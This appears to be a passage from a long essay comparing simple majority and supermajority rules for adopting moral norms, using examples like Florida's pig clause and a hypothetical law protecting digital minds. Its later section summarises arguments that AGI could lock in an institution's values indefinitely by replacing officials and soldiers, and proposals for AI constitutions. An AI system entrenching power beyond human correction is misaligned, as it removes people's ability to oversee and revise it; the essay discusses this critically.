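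Schwartzberg accepts part of this. She allows that a bias can have a moral or epistemic justification in a few settings, such as juries, but thinks it usually lacks one. She also concedes that majority rule can lead to injustice and make inequality worse. But she considers a supermajority rule a poor remedy, because it gives a veto to any minority that is large enough, powerful or not, and a vulnerable group may be too small to use it. She told Bullock and Long that an Indigenous people that needs to protect its water rights would do better with a veto over decisions about water than with a higher threshold for everything. For constitutional change in general, she would slow majorities down rather than raise the threshold.

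### Coalitions that can shift

McGann goes further and argues that simple majority rule protects minorities better than any supermajority rule. In one of his examples, eight voters form two groups of three and one group of two. Under simple majority rule, a proposal needs five votes, so any two groups can pass it, and the smallest group is as useful a partner as the others. If a proposal needs six votes, the two larger groups can still pass it together, but neither can pass it with only the smallest group's help, so the smallest group loses all its bargaining power. If it needs seven, every group has a veto, but this helps the smallest group only if it finds the existing law acceptable.

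His general result concerns the worst law that a voter could be stuck with, meaning one the voter could not overturn even with every willing ally. Raising the threshold may increase the number of such laws but can't free the voter from any of them, since a coalition large enough to win under the higher threshold is also large enough under the lower one. The worst of these laws is therefore never better under a higher threshold and may be worse. Thresholds below one half don't work as a general rule, because a group could then prefer each of two laws to the other. So people who didn't know their future interests, and who wanted above all to avoid the worst case, would choose simple majority rule.

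The result concerns escaping bad laws, but McGann admits that simple majority rule makes it just as easy for other people to overturn good ones. Someone who lives under tolerable laws, and expects them to stay tolerable, might prefer to make them hard to change. McGann doubts that anyone can be so sure. A high threshold protects a law's wording, but technology can still change its effects. For example, a law that lets people delete any software they own did little harm when software meant programs like spreadsheets, but it could do much more if some software became sentient.

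Majority coalitions can shift because, with three or more options, majority preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose that a parliament is choosing between full rights for digital minds, a ban on cruelty to them and no law at all, and that its members divide equally into three camps:

| Share of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | full rights | cruelty ban | no law |
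| One third | cruelty ban | no law | full rights |
| One third | no law | full rights | cruelty ban |

Two thirds of the members prefer full rights to the cruelty ban, two thirds prefer the ban to no law, and two thirds prefer no law to full rights. Whichever option is law, two thirds would prefer another. May's theorem can't resolve this, because it covers only two options and doesn't determine which two should come to a vote. A 70% rule would end the cycle, since no proposal could reach 70%, but only by keeping whichever option happened to be law already.

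McGann argues that the circling protects minorities. No group has lost for good, and a group outside the governing coalition can break up that coalition by offering one of its members a better deal. He adds that the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden, whose parliaments work by majority rule with few outside checks, don't seem especially unstable.

This defence suits parliaments better than referendums. Members of a parliament vote on many issues, so a minority can trade its support on one for protection on another. Millions of people answering a single Yes-or-No question can't bargain like that, and a minority that most people dislike may find no partners even in a parliament. Pigs and digital minds can't join a coalition, but people who care about them can, and those people need fewer allies to change the law under simple majority rule than under a supermajority rule.

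### The chance of being on the winning side

Another argument for simple majority rule starts from people who don't know which side they will be on. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asks which rule would frustrate such a person least often. He counts both decisions that other people impose, the source of Buchanan and Tullock's external costs, and proposals that the person wanted and didn't get. He assumes that all members of a committee are equally likely to vote Yes or No, that they vote independently, and that every frustration is equally bad. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority rule gives a typical member the lowest chance of supporting a motion that fails or opposing one that passes.

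There is a short way to see why. If a member's own vote decides the result, the member is certain to be on the winning side. Otherwise, the other members have already settled the result, and the member has an even chance of agreeing with it. So

P(winning side) = ½ + ½ × P(own vote decides the result).

If a proposal needs *k* votes, one member's vote decides the result when exactly *k* − 1 of the others vote Yes. When everyone is equally likely to vote either way, the others are most likely to split evenly, so members get their way most often under simple majority rule. In a committee of five, they get their way about 69% of the time under that rule, 62.5% if a proposal needs four votes, and about 53% under unanimity.

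The advantage shrinks as the body grows. With 101 voters, the chance is 54.0% under simple majority rule and 50.5% under a 60% rule. With a million, both chances are close to 50%, because so many independent, evenly divided voters would almost always split nearly in half.

Blocs also change the calculation. Rae points out that three members of a committee of five could agree to vote together, settling their common position by majority among themselves. Each of them would then get their way 12/16 of the time instead of 11/16. The two left out would drop to 8/16, no better than chance. Simple majority rule therefore serves people who expect to change sides better than those who expect a permanent bloc to exclude them.

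Nakada and colleagues drop Rae's assumptions about how people will vote and test a rule against every possible probability distribution of votes. A rule passes if, under each distribution, at least one person is on the winning side more than half the time. A rule that fails is hard to defend because, for some distribution, everyone would do at least as well under the opposite rule, which reverses every decision. With an odd number of voters, simple majority rule is the only anonymous rule that passes.

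Their example is a group of nine under a two-thirds rule, which requires six Yes votes. The result differs from the one under simple majority rule only when five vote Yes and four vote No. The proposal then fails, which satisfies four people instead of five. If every vote split this way and the members took turns in the minority, each would be on the winning side only four times in nine.

This is an extreme case. Every other split puts at least five of the nine on the winning side, so the two-thirds rule can fail the test only if at least half of all votes are 5 to 4 in favour of change. But people who want a high threshold for moral norms expect skilled campaigns to produce many narrow majorities for change. If a series of proposals each won 54% of the vote and failed under a 60% rule, the average voter would be on the losing side 54% of the time. A defender of the high threshold can accept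 this and reply that voters are better off losing when a clever argument has misled them. Rae's measure doesn't allow for that, because it counts every result that matches a person's vote as a success.

Nakada and colleagues also describe how a supermajority rule could win unanimous support for a bad reason. If supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them, both sides will welcome a two-thirds rule because they expect to win under it, but at least one side must be wrong.

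### When the options are not alike

In his Law & Liberty post, Rappaport accepts that supermajority rules violate neutrality. He replies that this shows only that they privilege one option and need a justification for doing so, which he and McGinnis always try to give. He also thinks democracy itself must be justified by its results, so a contestable, abstract notion of equality is not a good enough reason to keep an inferior rule.

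This is a good answer to anyone who treats May's theorem as proof that supermajority rules are wrong, because May proved what follows from neutrality without proving that every choice should be neutral. Defenders of supermajority rules still have to justify them, though, and McGinnis and Rappaport's own justifications don't cover an ordinary statute on digital minds. Appealing to results is also hard when voters disagree about which results are good. Supporters and opponents of the statute would judge the same voting rule differently by its results, and a fair procedure is useful partly because it lets them settle the matter without resolving that disagreement.

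Some decisions plainly call for a voting rule that isn't neutral. If every juror in a criminal trial switched sides, the verdict shouldn't always switch too, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In *Equality, Majority Rule, and Supermajorities* (2013), a chapter of *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg draws on Rousseau and Condorcet to make this point, and accepts that a supermajority rule can be valuable where one error is especially grave. She would also allow supermajority rules for a narrow set of civil and political rights that protect people's ability to form judgments.

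Rae's approach gives a rough idea of how large the difference in cost must be. He notes that a conservative might mind an unwanted change more than an unwanted failure to change. Suppose that each opponent of a law that passes loses *w* times as much as each supporter of a law that fails. If a share *s* votes Yes, passing the law causes less total frustration than rejecting it when *s* > *w*(1 − *s*), or

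*s* > *w*/(1 + *w*).

If the losses are equal, the best threshold is one half. A 60% threshold is best if opponents lose one and a half times as much as supporters, and two thirds is best if they lose twice as much.

For many moral laws, the average opponent probably doesn't lose so much more. Most of the Floridians who voted against the pig clause surely kept no pigs, and its supporters were not the ones it would protect. A few farmers stood to lose the most if the clause passed, and the sows if it failed. The formula leaves out the sows because they had no vote.

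A threshold below one half can also be justified when wrongly rejecting a proposal is worse than wrongly passing it. As Rae notes, the US Supreme Court will hear a case if four of its nine justices want to. If deleting a mind that can suffer is much worse than needlessly restricting its owner, the referendum should perhaps have a low threshold too. To depart from neutrality, people have to decide which mistake is worse. The two sides of a moral dispute often disagree about that, and simple majority rule lets them vote without settling it first.

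### Fairness and correctness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes two ways philosophers judge voting rules. They can judge a rule procedurally, by whether it responds fairly to everyone's votes, or epistemically, by whether it tends to find the right answer. May's theorem is purely procedural because none of its conditions concerns whether an option is right. Simple majority rule therefore satisfies them just as well when a false argument has persuaded 54 of the 100 voters.

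Condorcet's model also favours simple majority rule when both options are equally likely to be right before the vote and wrongly choosing either one would be equally harmful. These assumptions treat the options alike, much as neutrality does, so someone who rejects either assumption can accept May's theorem and still want a higher threshold.

May's theorem also takes the votes as given, whatever caused people to cast them, so it can't settle whether a society should trust votes that an AI-written campaign has won. But the equality argument does apply to a supermajority rule meant to guard against such campaigns. A 60% rule weights votes by the option they support, so a carefully considered Yes vote counts for less than a No vote prompted by a misleading advertisement, even one written by an AI system. Since skilled persuasion can serve either side, a defender of the rule still has to explain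 why unreliable votes for the old norm should prevail over a larger number of unreliable votes for the new one.

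## The middle position: repeated votes, two-way bars and easier repeal

People who want a high threshold for new moral norms often fear that a campaign will briefly win a majority and write its view into law. A society could respond by requiring the majority to win again later. It could also require the same large majority from both sides, or make a law passed in a moment of enthusiasm easy to repeal. Supporters hope to slow change driven by persuasion without giving either side a lasting advantage.

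### Winning more than once

Schwartzberg calls her alternative to supermajority rules "complex majoritarianism". More than half the votes is still enough to win, she told Bullock and Long, but the majority doesn't have to get its way at once. A constitution can impose a delay or require successive majorities to approve the same change. It can also require different kinds of majority, such as majorities of the population, of the states and in both houses of Congress.

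Under a two-vote rule, the 54% who supported protecting digital minds could pass the law by winning a second vote, perhaps a year later. A 60% rule would block the law for as long as support stayed at 54%, even with a vote every year for a century.

Suppose a proposal must win two votes in a row to pass. Most people usually oppose it, but a good campaign gives it a one-in-ten chance of winning any particular vote, and each campaign's effect wears off before the next. If its supporters can try ten times, they have a 65% chance of winning at least once but only an 8% chance of ever winning twice in a row. A proposal with a nine-in-ten chance each time has a 97% chance of winning twice in a row by the fourth vote, so the rule mostly just delays it. These figures assume that persuasion fades between votes, because if persuaded voters stay persuaded, the second vote gives the same result as the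 first.

In *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, a short review of her book, the legal scholar Eric Posner objects that requiring two votes separated in time also favours the status quo unless people's preferences stay the same, which he thinks unlikely. Schwartzberg rejects supermajority rules because they favour the status quo, he writes, but also accepts that some such bias is justified so that people can plan their lives. He adds that there are other ways to encourage deliberation.

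Posner is right that the two-vote rule isn't neutral. If Yes wins the first vote and No the second, the status quo stands, and it would still stand if every voter had voted the other way both times. But the rule favours the status quo only when the two votes have different results, while a 60% rule favours it even against a steady majority that falls short of 60%. The two-vote rule also counts Yes and No votes equally within each vote, which answers part of Schwartzberg's complaint about unequal respect for people's judgments.

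Holding a third vote whenever the first two have different results would make the rule neutral, because reversing every ballot would reverse the result of the series. It would also weaken the filter slightly, since the proposal with a one-in-ten chance of winning each vote would get through a single series 2.8% of the time instead of 1%. The old law would still apply during the voting, which matters if its victims are dying.

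Requiring different kinds of majority can give some minorities a stronger veto than a 60% rule would. In a federation with very unequal states, half the states may hold well under 40% of the people, and they could block a change if the rule requires a majority of states. This veto goes to people in small states whether or not they are vulnerable.

Posner thinks some bias towards the status quo is good. He notes that almost all clubs, companies and charities use supermajority rules, to keep things stable and to stop temporary majorities from taking what belongs to minorities. This is some evidence that people find the rules useful. But someone who dislikes a club's rules can leave, which is harder for a citizen and impossible for a farm animal. A rule that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal can also stay in force after it has stopped being popular.

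### The same bar for both sides

In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List (2003) defend a symmetric supermajority rule, which requires the same large majority for either option. With a 60% threshold, the 54 votes for protecting digital minds would produce no verdict instead of a defeat.

Goodin and List show that anyone choosing a voting rule has to give up one of three attractive properties:

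| Rule | A minority can block a verdict | Neutral | Always gives a verdict unless the votes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | no | yes | yes |
| 60% for change, otherwise the status quo | yes | no | yes |
| 60% for either side | yes | yes | no |

An example with 100 voters shows why. Suppose that any 41 of them can block a Yes verdict. A neutral rule also lets any 41 block a No verdict. If 54 vote Yes and 46 vote No, the 46 can block Yes and the 54 can block No, so there is no verdict.

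The symmetric rule keeps May's conditions of neutrality and anonymity, and it also keeps decisiveness because a deadlock counts as a result. It gives up only part of positive responsiveness, because an extra vote may fail to break a tie but never hurts the option it supports. If 41 of 100 people vote Yes, another 19 have to join them before Yes wins. Goodin and List prove that every rule meeting the remaining conditions requires one side to lead by some margin. These rules range from simple majority rule to one whose margin is larger than the electorate, so that every vote ends in deadlock.

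They also give an epistemic argument for the rule. One of their examples is a drug for a mildly unpleasant condition, with mild side effects at worst. The state might license it as a treatment if the evidence makes it 90% certain that it works, and ban it if the evidence makes it 90% certain that it does more harm than good. If the evidence meets neither bar, the state would assume neither conclusion, and shops could sell the drug as a folk remedy without official approval.

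In Condorcet's model, suppose that the odds are even before the vote and each voter is right with probability *p*. If the winning option must have a probability above *c* of being right, the required margin is the smallest whole number greater than

log(1/*c* − 1) ÷ log(1/*p* − 1).

If voters are right 60% of the time and the standard is 95%, this quotient is about 7.3, so the winner needs a margin of 8 votes, or 54 to 46 in a body of 100. A standard of 99% would require 56 to 44. On these assumptions, even a strict standard of proof doesn't justify a 60% threshold in a body of this size. If the old norm is already more likely to be right before the vote, the same standard of proof leads to different thresholds for the two sides.

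### What to do when neither side wins

A vote that decides nothing still has consequences. Goodin and List quote Rae, who challenges anyone who thinks a society can put off a decision about abortion to explain the postponement to a pregnant woman. They also describe Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, in which candidates needed the support of more than half of all registered voters. Low turnout left many seats empty, which helped the Communist Party and the old Soviet elite. A deadlock over digital minds would similarly leave owners free to delete them. The No side would get what it wanted, though it couldn't claim that the public had rejected the law.

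Goodin and List suggest two ways to settle such cases. One is to let judges draw conclusions from propositions that have already won large majorities. This is risky if the majorities are too small. Suppose a parliament considers three propositions: the law should forbid cruelty to anything that can suffer, digital minds can suffer, and the law should forbid cruelty to digital minds. A third of the members accept all three, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Two thirds then accept each premise, but two thirds reject the conclusion, so judges who drew it would be overruling most of the parliament.

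The danger disappears if more than two thirds accept each premise. Fewer than a third then reject each one, so fewer than two thirds reject at least one. Everyone else accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion, so fewer than two thirds can oppose it. The required share grows with the number of propositions, to more than three quarters for four and more than seven eighths for eight, so the method suits short and obvious inferences. It is unlikely to settle the referendum, because the disagreement is about whether digital minds can suffer.

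The other suggestion is to let lower levels of government decide whenever the national vote is inconclusive. Similarly, when appeal court judges split evenly, the lower court's ruling stands. This favours a particular decision-maker but neither option in advance, because the lower court could have ruled either way. Goodin and List's examples include the US Supreme Court, which neither recognised a right to physician-assisted suicide nor prohibited the practice, leaving the matter to the states.

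This could work reasonably well for pig farming, where one state can ban crates while its neighbour waits to see what happens to farms and prices. It would work less well for digital minds, because owners could move their programs to a more permissive state in minutes. Goodin and List's lower levels also include private individuals. If the decision about deleting a program passes down to its owner, the result is the same as a win for No.

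### One threshold to adopt and another to repeal

A rule can also favour one side by making a norm easier or harder to repeal than it was to adopt. Using a simple majority and 60% as the two thresholds gives four combinations:

| To adopt | To repeal | Effect | Mistake it makes likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Simple majority | The law follows the current majority | Short-lived mistakes of both kinds |
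| Simple majority | 60% | One narrow win can last for decades | Lasting mistaken adoption |
| 60% | Simple majority | New norms are hard to pass and easy to lose | Mistaken rejection |
| 60% | 60% | Whichever norm is in force tends to stay | Mistaken rejection, and old mistakes that are hard to undo |

If passing and repealing a law both require 60% support, two countries with the same opinions can have different laws. Suppose support for protecting digital minds once reached 60% in one country but never rose above 59% in the other, then settled at 50% in both. The first country would keep its law and the second would still have none.

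Rules that make a norm easy to adopt but hard to repeal are the most dangerous for anyone worried about persuasion. Suppose that 54 of 100 voters support a norm after a brilliant campaign, which is enough to adopt it, and that repeal needs 60 votes. Over the next few years, 13 of the 54 find a flaw in the argument and change their minds. Voters now favor repeal by 59 to 41, but the norm stays. The campaign needed a majority only once, and 41 supporters are now enough to keep the norm in place.

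Florida's pig clause, which passed with 54.8% of the vote but now takes 60% to repeal, is in this position. If the same people voted again, more than a quarter of the clause's original supporters could switch sides and repeal would still fail. This protection gives campaigners a strong reason to put new norms into constitutions while opinion is on their side.

### Should a majority bind its successors?

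One argument for entrenchment treats it as precommitment. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards the rocks. A society may also know that a war, a panic or a clever campaign could persuade it to give up something it values. Goodin and List mention economists who similarly want central bankers to decide by supermajority, to keep them to their long-term aims when short-term temptations arise.

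Another argument is that a small or unpopular minority, which can't count on winning votes, is safer if an ordinary majority can't take away its rights. This is especially important for the rights that let people correct mistakes later. For example, a majority that takes away its opponents' right to vote also removes the voters most likely to restore that right.

In *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), Schwartzberg argues against entrenchment on the grounds that lawmakers are fallible and must be able to correct themselves. The comparison with Ulysses tying himself to the mast is weak because he bound only himself, for a short time, against a danger he understood. A majority that entrenches a norm also binds those who voted against it and people not yet born, often without knowing whether the norm will prevent harm or cause it.

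Entrenchment may not prevent change. Schwartzberg told Bullock and Long that when a constitution is too hard to amend, judges end up adapting it to current needs, although they are by design less accountable than legislators. She would also make ordinary laws easier to revisit. She thinks every attempt to pass major legislation in the United States seems to have extremely high stakes because passing it is so hard. Easier change might at first lead Congress to pass laws and soon repeal them, and she names Obamacare as a possible example, but she expects things to settle down over time.

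The argument from fallibility is strongest when later voters know something that earlier voters didn't. People who have lived under a law for ten years have seen what it does, which is better evidence than anything in the original campaign. But if the only change is that the other side has bought a better AI system, the later majority may be no wiser than the earlier one. Easy repeal also can't help those who don't survive until the mistake is corrected. If a country protected digital minds, repealed the law after two years and passed it again two years later, the new law would not bring back the minds that owners had deleted in between.

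These arguments best support entrenching a few rights that future correction depends on, and leaving most other moral norms open to repeal by a simple majority. They don't justify entrenching a norm just because its supporters currently have enough votes to do it.

### Should a threshold have to pass its own test?

Florida's 60% rule passed with 58% of the vote, so it would have failed under its own standard. Since 1998, Oregon has required any measure that would impose a supermajority requirement on future ballot measures to win that same share of the vote itself, according to Ballotpedia's *California Vote Requirements for Initiatives Requiring Supermajority Votes Amendment (2026)*.

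California came close to voting on a similar rule. In 2023, its legislature proposed ACA 13, a constitutional amendment. If citizens proposed an amendment that raised the threshold for future state or local measures to two thirds, for example, that amendment would itself have needed two thirds of the vote. ACA 13 was due on the ballot in November 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Constitutional Amendment No. 21* (2026) withdrew it in June.

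The withdrawal accompanied a deal over taxes. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, an anti-tax group, had sponsored an initiative to require a two-thirds vote for more local taxes. ACA 13 would have made that initiative much harder to pass, and the association called it a "poison pill" in its news release, *Taxpayers Win in Sacramento with Unprecedented Support for Two-Thirds Vote Requirement* (2026). The association dropped its initiative, and legislators put a narrower measure, Proposition 43, on the ballot instead. Proposition 43 would have required a two-thirds vote for local taxes that citizens propose for a specific purpose, but it needed only a simple majority to pass, an irony that Garza (2026) pointed out in *Supermajority requirements are undemocratic. So is Proposition 43*. Voters still rejected it, CBS News reported in *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*.

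ACA 13 had a similar weakness. It would have imposed thresholds as high as two thirds on some initiatives while needing only a simple majority itself. It also covered only amendments proposed by citizens, so it wouldn't have applied to Proposition 43, which came from the legislature. Business opponents complained that legislators would keep a power that voters would lose.

The case for such a rule is that people who think 51% is too small a majority for an important change can't easily claim that it's enough to change how everyone's votes count from then on. But this argument works only if the reason for the threshold also applies to the proposal that creates it. Florida's rule covered all constitutional amendments and was itself a constitutional amendment, so the argument fully applies. Proposition 43 covered taxes but wasn't itself a tax, so its supporters could consistently believe that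 voters are too willing to tax other people but able to choose a voting rule.

Someone who wants a 60% threshold only for moral norms could give the same reply, though it is less convincing here. A rule that makes moral reform harder favours one side of moral disputes, and skilled persuasion can help pass it just as it can help pass a reform. In 1998, for example, Utah's voters adopted a two-thirds requirement for initiatives on the taking of wildlife. Anyone who worries that a clever campaign could win a ban on some kind of hunting should also worry that one could win a rule making such bans almost impossible.

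A threshold can pass its own test and still be a bad one, since 60% of voters can support a rule because it protects their advantages over the other 40%. The test also doesn't make the rule easier to remove. By the same logic, a return to simple majority rule should need only a simple majority, but in Florida it would take 60%.

The test would have made no difference to the main proposals in November 2026, when voters in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah voted on whether to require 60% approval for some constitutional amendments. Sabino (2026), in *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States*, reports projections that all three proposals would lose by double-digit margins.

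### Norms that AI could preserve

Entrenched norms have so far depended on people to uphold them. Florida's pig clause, for example, works only while officials enforce it and judges apply it. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make some norms far more durable. The essay defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

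The founders of an institution could store their values in AI systems able to apply them to new cases. They could keep many copies in different places and use digital error correction to prevent small faults from building up. If a system's judgments seemed to have drifted, its supervisors could start a fresh copy of the original and compare the two. AI systems could also replace the officials and soldiers whose disobedience has brought down past regimes. These systems don't die of old age, so they wouldn't have to hand power to a generation with different views. According to the essay, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed such an institution, it could pursue its founders' values for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

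This claim is about what would be possible, and the essay mostly leaves aside how likely it is. It assumes that people will learn to give AI systems the values they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. The essay also expresses less confidence that an AI system's values would stay fixed as it learned than that people could store a record of those values without errors. But lock-in could happen gradually, with a dominant group securing its position for a few decades and then extending it step by step. In that case, there might never be a single decision that a society could subject to a 60% threshold.

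*AGI and Lock-in* leaves room for some lasting norms. Locking in bad values could be a catastrophe, but securing some basic human rights might be good, and some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. The essay leans towards institutions that resist change except through approved routes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such institutions could still be corrected, but they could also be changed by anyone who can win votes or arguments with bad reasons.

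Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on morality, but only after checking that they are willing to change their values in response to new evidence. The proposal also requires that their basic desires change only for good reasons. People could ask professional philosophers to compare the AIs with the best human philosophers to test whether they are good enough at philosophy.

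These conditions describe the right kind of mind, but they don't solve the problem of persuasion. An AI that changes its values in response to good arguments may also change them in response to bad ones it can't refute. Philosophers disagree about many of the questions involved, so their approval would be an uncertain guide. If millions of copies of one model made the decisions, a single misleading argument might convince them all, and their agreement would then be no better evidence than one vote.

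In an openly speculative 2026 post, the blogger Beren suggests instead giving AI a constitution that protects the conditions for further moral inquiry. The AI would stop anyone, including itself, from closing off that inquiry, rather than try to bring about a final account of what is good. Actions would face very high hurdles if they permanently ruled out possibilities that might turn out to be valuable, removed the institutions that oversee AI, or took moral status away from beings that already had it. Easily reversible changes would face much lower hurdles.

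Several of Beren's safeguards deal directly with persuasion. Independent validators would check the evidence behind each moral change, to prevent a powerful AI from selecting evidence to fit a conclusion. A public record of every change would let people return to an earlier point if they later found a mistake. Minorities would have a limited number of vetoes, so they couldn't block everything. Beren doesn't explain in detail how to build any of this, and accepts that the constitution would itself contain moral commitments. It would therefore entrench some values to keep others open.

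Requiring larger majorities for changes that are harder to reverse has a clear advantage over a 60% threshold for all new moral norms, because it focuses on the mistakes that people can't undo. It would also separate two proposals about digital minds that are easy to confuse. It favours a low threshold for a law against deleting them, because the law is reversible if a simple majority can repeal it, whereas deletion is permanent unless someone keeps a copy. It favours a higher threshold for giving them the vote, which could be impossible to reverse once they outnumbered humans.

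Beren's rule against removing moral status makes granting it hard to reverse, so by Beren's own principle, granting it should face a high hurdle too. A society that wants to protect digital minds quickly, before it can fully check the arguments for doing so, would have to make that protection easy to withdraw.

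## Does the existing norm deserve an advantage?

A 60% rule gives whichever norm is already law an advantage over any proposal to replace it. In the worked example with Condorcet's model, a high threshold made sense because the example assumed that most new proposals were wrong. Defenders of the rule need grounds for a similar assumption. They also need to show that the advantage belongs in the voting rule and not just in each voter's judgment.

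### Voters who already lean towards the law

Whatever the voting rule, voters can also favour a law simply because it is the law.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, measured how strongly people favor the status quo. They gave 486 students, mostly first-year business students, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students imagined inheriting a large sum of money and chose among four investments. Others imagined inheriting a portfolio already largely invested in one of the four, which they could change at almost no cost. Across the main questions, 46 of the 66 options were most popular when they were the status quo, less popular when no option was, and least popular when another option was.

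If a share *N* of people choose an option in the neutral version, the results roughly fit these two lines:

share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83*N*

share when another option is the status quo = 0.83*N*

With two equally popular options, the status quo would win by about 59% to 41%. Samuelson and Zeckhauser apply this to an election between an incumbent and a challenger, but only as a metaphor. Applied to a referendum in the same spirit, the second line gives the support that a proposal would need among voters with no such lean:

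| Rule | Yes votes needed | Equivalent support in a neutral choice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | just over 50% | about 60% |
| 60% | 60% | about 72% |
| Two thirds | 66.7% | about 80% |

On these figures, simple majority rule already works much like a 60% rule would among neutral voters. The 54% vote to protect digital minds would have been 65% in a neutral choice.

The exact numbers deserve little trust outside the experiment. The students answered hypothetical questions without pay, and their lean toward the status quo was weaker when they had a strong preference, as many people do on moral questions. But the effect seems real. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, that repeated four original scenarios and found the effect in all but one, the choice of a car's colour.

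One of the original questions resembled a public policy decision. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous figure was 300,000. The earlier allocation still influenced the students, even though they departed a long way from it.

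Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real choices at Harvard, where employees could change their health plan every year but only about 3% did. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33% of long-standing members had the old Blue Cross plan, compared with 12% of new members. Some employees may have had good reason to stay, since changing plans could mean changing doctors.

Voters already give the existing norm an advantage, and a high voting threshold adds to it. If voters have good reasons to prefer the norm, their votes already reflect those reasons, so the threshold gives them extra weight. It makes the error larger if their reasons are bad. Defenders of the threshold therefore need a reason for keeping the norm that voters tend to overlook, or evidence that campaigns push voters too far toward change.

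### What experience and reliance can justify

Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), argued that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have learned over many generations. A practice that has served a society tolerably well for ages may be wiser than anyone can explain. If so, a clever argument against it is a poor reason to abolish it. This gives some support to a supermajority requirement, because voters can't easily weigh reasons that nobody can state.

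Burke also wanted restraints on majorities. He wrote that society requires people's inclinations to be thwarted often, "even in the mass and body", by a power outside themselves. But in the same passage he wrote that liberties and restraints vary with times and circumstances, and that it is foolish to settle them by an abstract rule. A 60% threshold for every new moral norm looks like such a rule.

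How strongly a norm's survival counts in its favor depends on the conditions it survived. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) examines a similar argument about evolved traits. The human heart is probably close to the right size for the body, because natural selection would have removed much worse sizes. But a taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors when food was scarce, harms people who can easily buy chocolate. Survival is good evidence only if circumstances have stayed the same, there has been time to find better alternatives, and whatever helps a trait survive also makes life go well.

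Norms can also fail to meet the same conditions. The norm that owners may delete their software has a long record, but only with software that couldn't suffer. Burke's argument therefore supports, at most, a higher bar for changing some norms, and someone still has to judge which norms have passed a relevant test.

People also make plans based on existing laws. A farmer who has borrowed money to install sow crates relied on the law that allowed them. That reliance is a reason to change the law slowly or to compensate the farmer, whether 51% or 71% voted for the change. Florida's pig clause, for example, took effect six years after the vote.

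People's need to plan is a somewhat better argument for a high bar when opinion is almost evenly divided. If support for a law moves between 48% and 52%, the law could go in and out of force every few years under simple majority rule. A 60% threshold for both adoption and repeal would stop this, but requiring two successive majorities would also reduce it.

### The cost of changing and the value of what exists

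The burden of changing a norm can outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord think few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but switching might still be a mistake for the United States. They add that the burden of switching is easy to exaggerate, because it comes only once while the benefits can be permanent.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) imagines switching a custom without trouble or expense. A genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, change the road signs by magic, and have drivers wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would see no reason for Parliament to prefer the left then. If so, the case for keeping left rests on the trouble and expense of switching, not on the age of the custom.

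Voters can weigh that cost against a proposal's benefits, but a fixed threshold doesn't vary with it. For example, replacing every sow crate in a state costs far more than forbidding farmers to build new ones, but both proposals need the same support under a 60% rule.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defends existing things on grounds that don't depend on such costs. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) argues for a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Nebel illustrates this with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. The new children, however good, don't make up for the loss of the children who died. Cohen thinks people should value many things in this way, as the particular things they are.

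Bader, in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, puts the view as a formula. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing deserves. Replacement is justified only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Cohen's principle concerns how much better the new thing must be, whereas a vote measures how many people prefer it. A proposal could win 90% of the vote because nearly everyone thinks it slightly better than the old norm, and that slight improvement might not satisfy the principle. Another could win only 54%, from voters who correctly think it far better. So even someone who accepts Cohen's principle has little reason to turn it into a 60% threshold, though they do have a reason to consider what a reform would destroy.

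Other philosophers explain Cohen's examples without his principle. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, says we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them and breaking those attachments is painful. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that someone who judges acts by their consequences can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. On either account, voters can include the loss when they weigh a change's advantages and disadvantages, so a special rule adds less.

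### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce a certain quantity, they should explain why the present amount happens to be the best available. If they can't, there is reason to suspect bias, because it would be a coincidence if the present amount were exactly right.

Their main example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people expect it to have bad consequences, but hardly anyone wants to make people less intelligent. For pigs, the quantity could be the minimum space the law requires for a sow. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering it has to explain what is special about the current figure.

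The test doesn't fit every moral norm well, because it works best for small changes in something that comes in degrees. The first law to protect digital minds would be a large step. But we can ask a similar question about the voting rule. If the law against deleting digital minds were already in force and 54% of voters wanted to repeal it, would defenders of the 60% rule let the other 46% keep it?

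Those who answer no are defending owners' freedom to delete, not existing norms in general. They may have a good argument for that freedom, as Gaus thought he had for a presumption against coercion, but they should make it openly. Those who answer yes are consistent, but they still need to explain why the earlier law should prevail. They could use Burke's or Cohen's reasons, among others.

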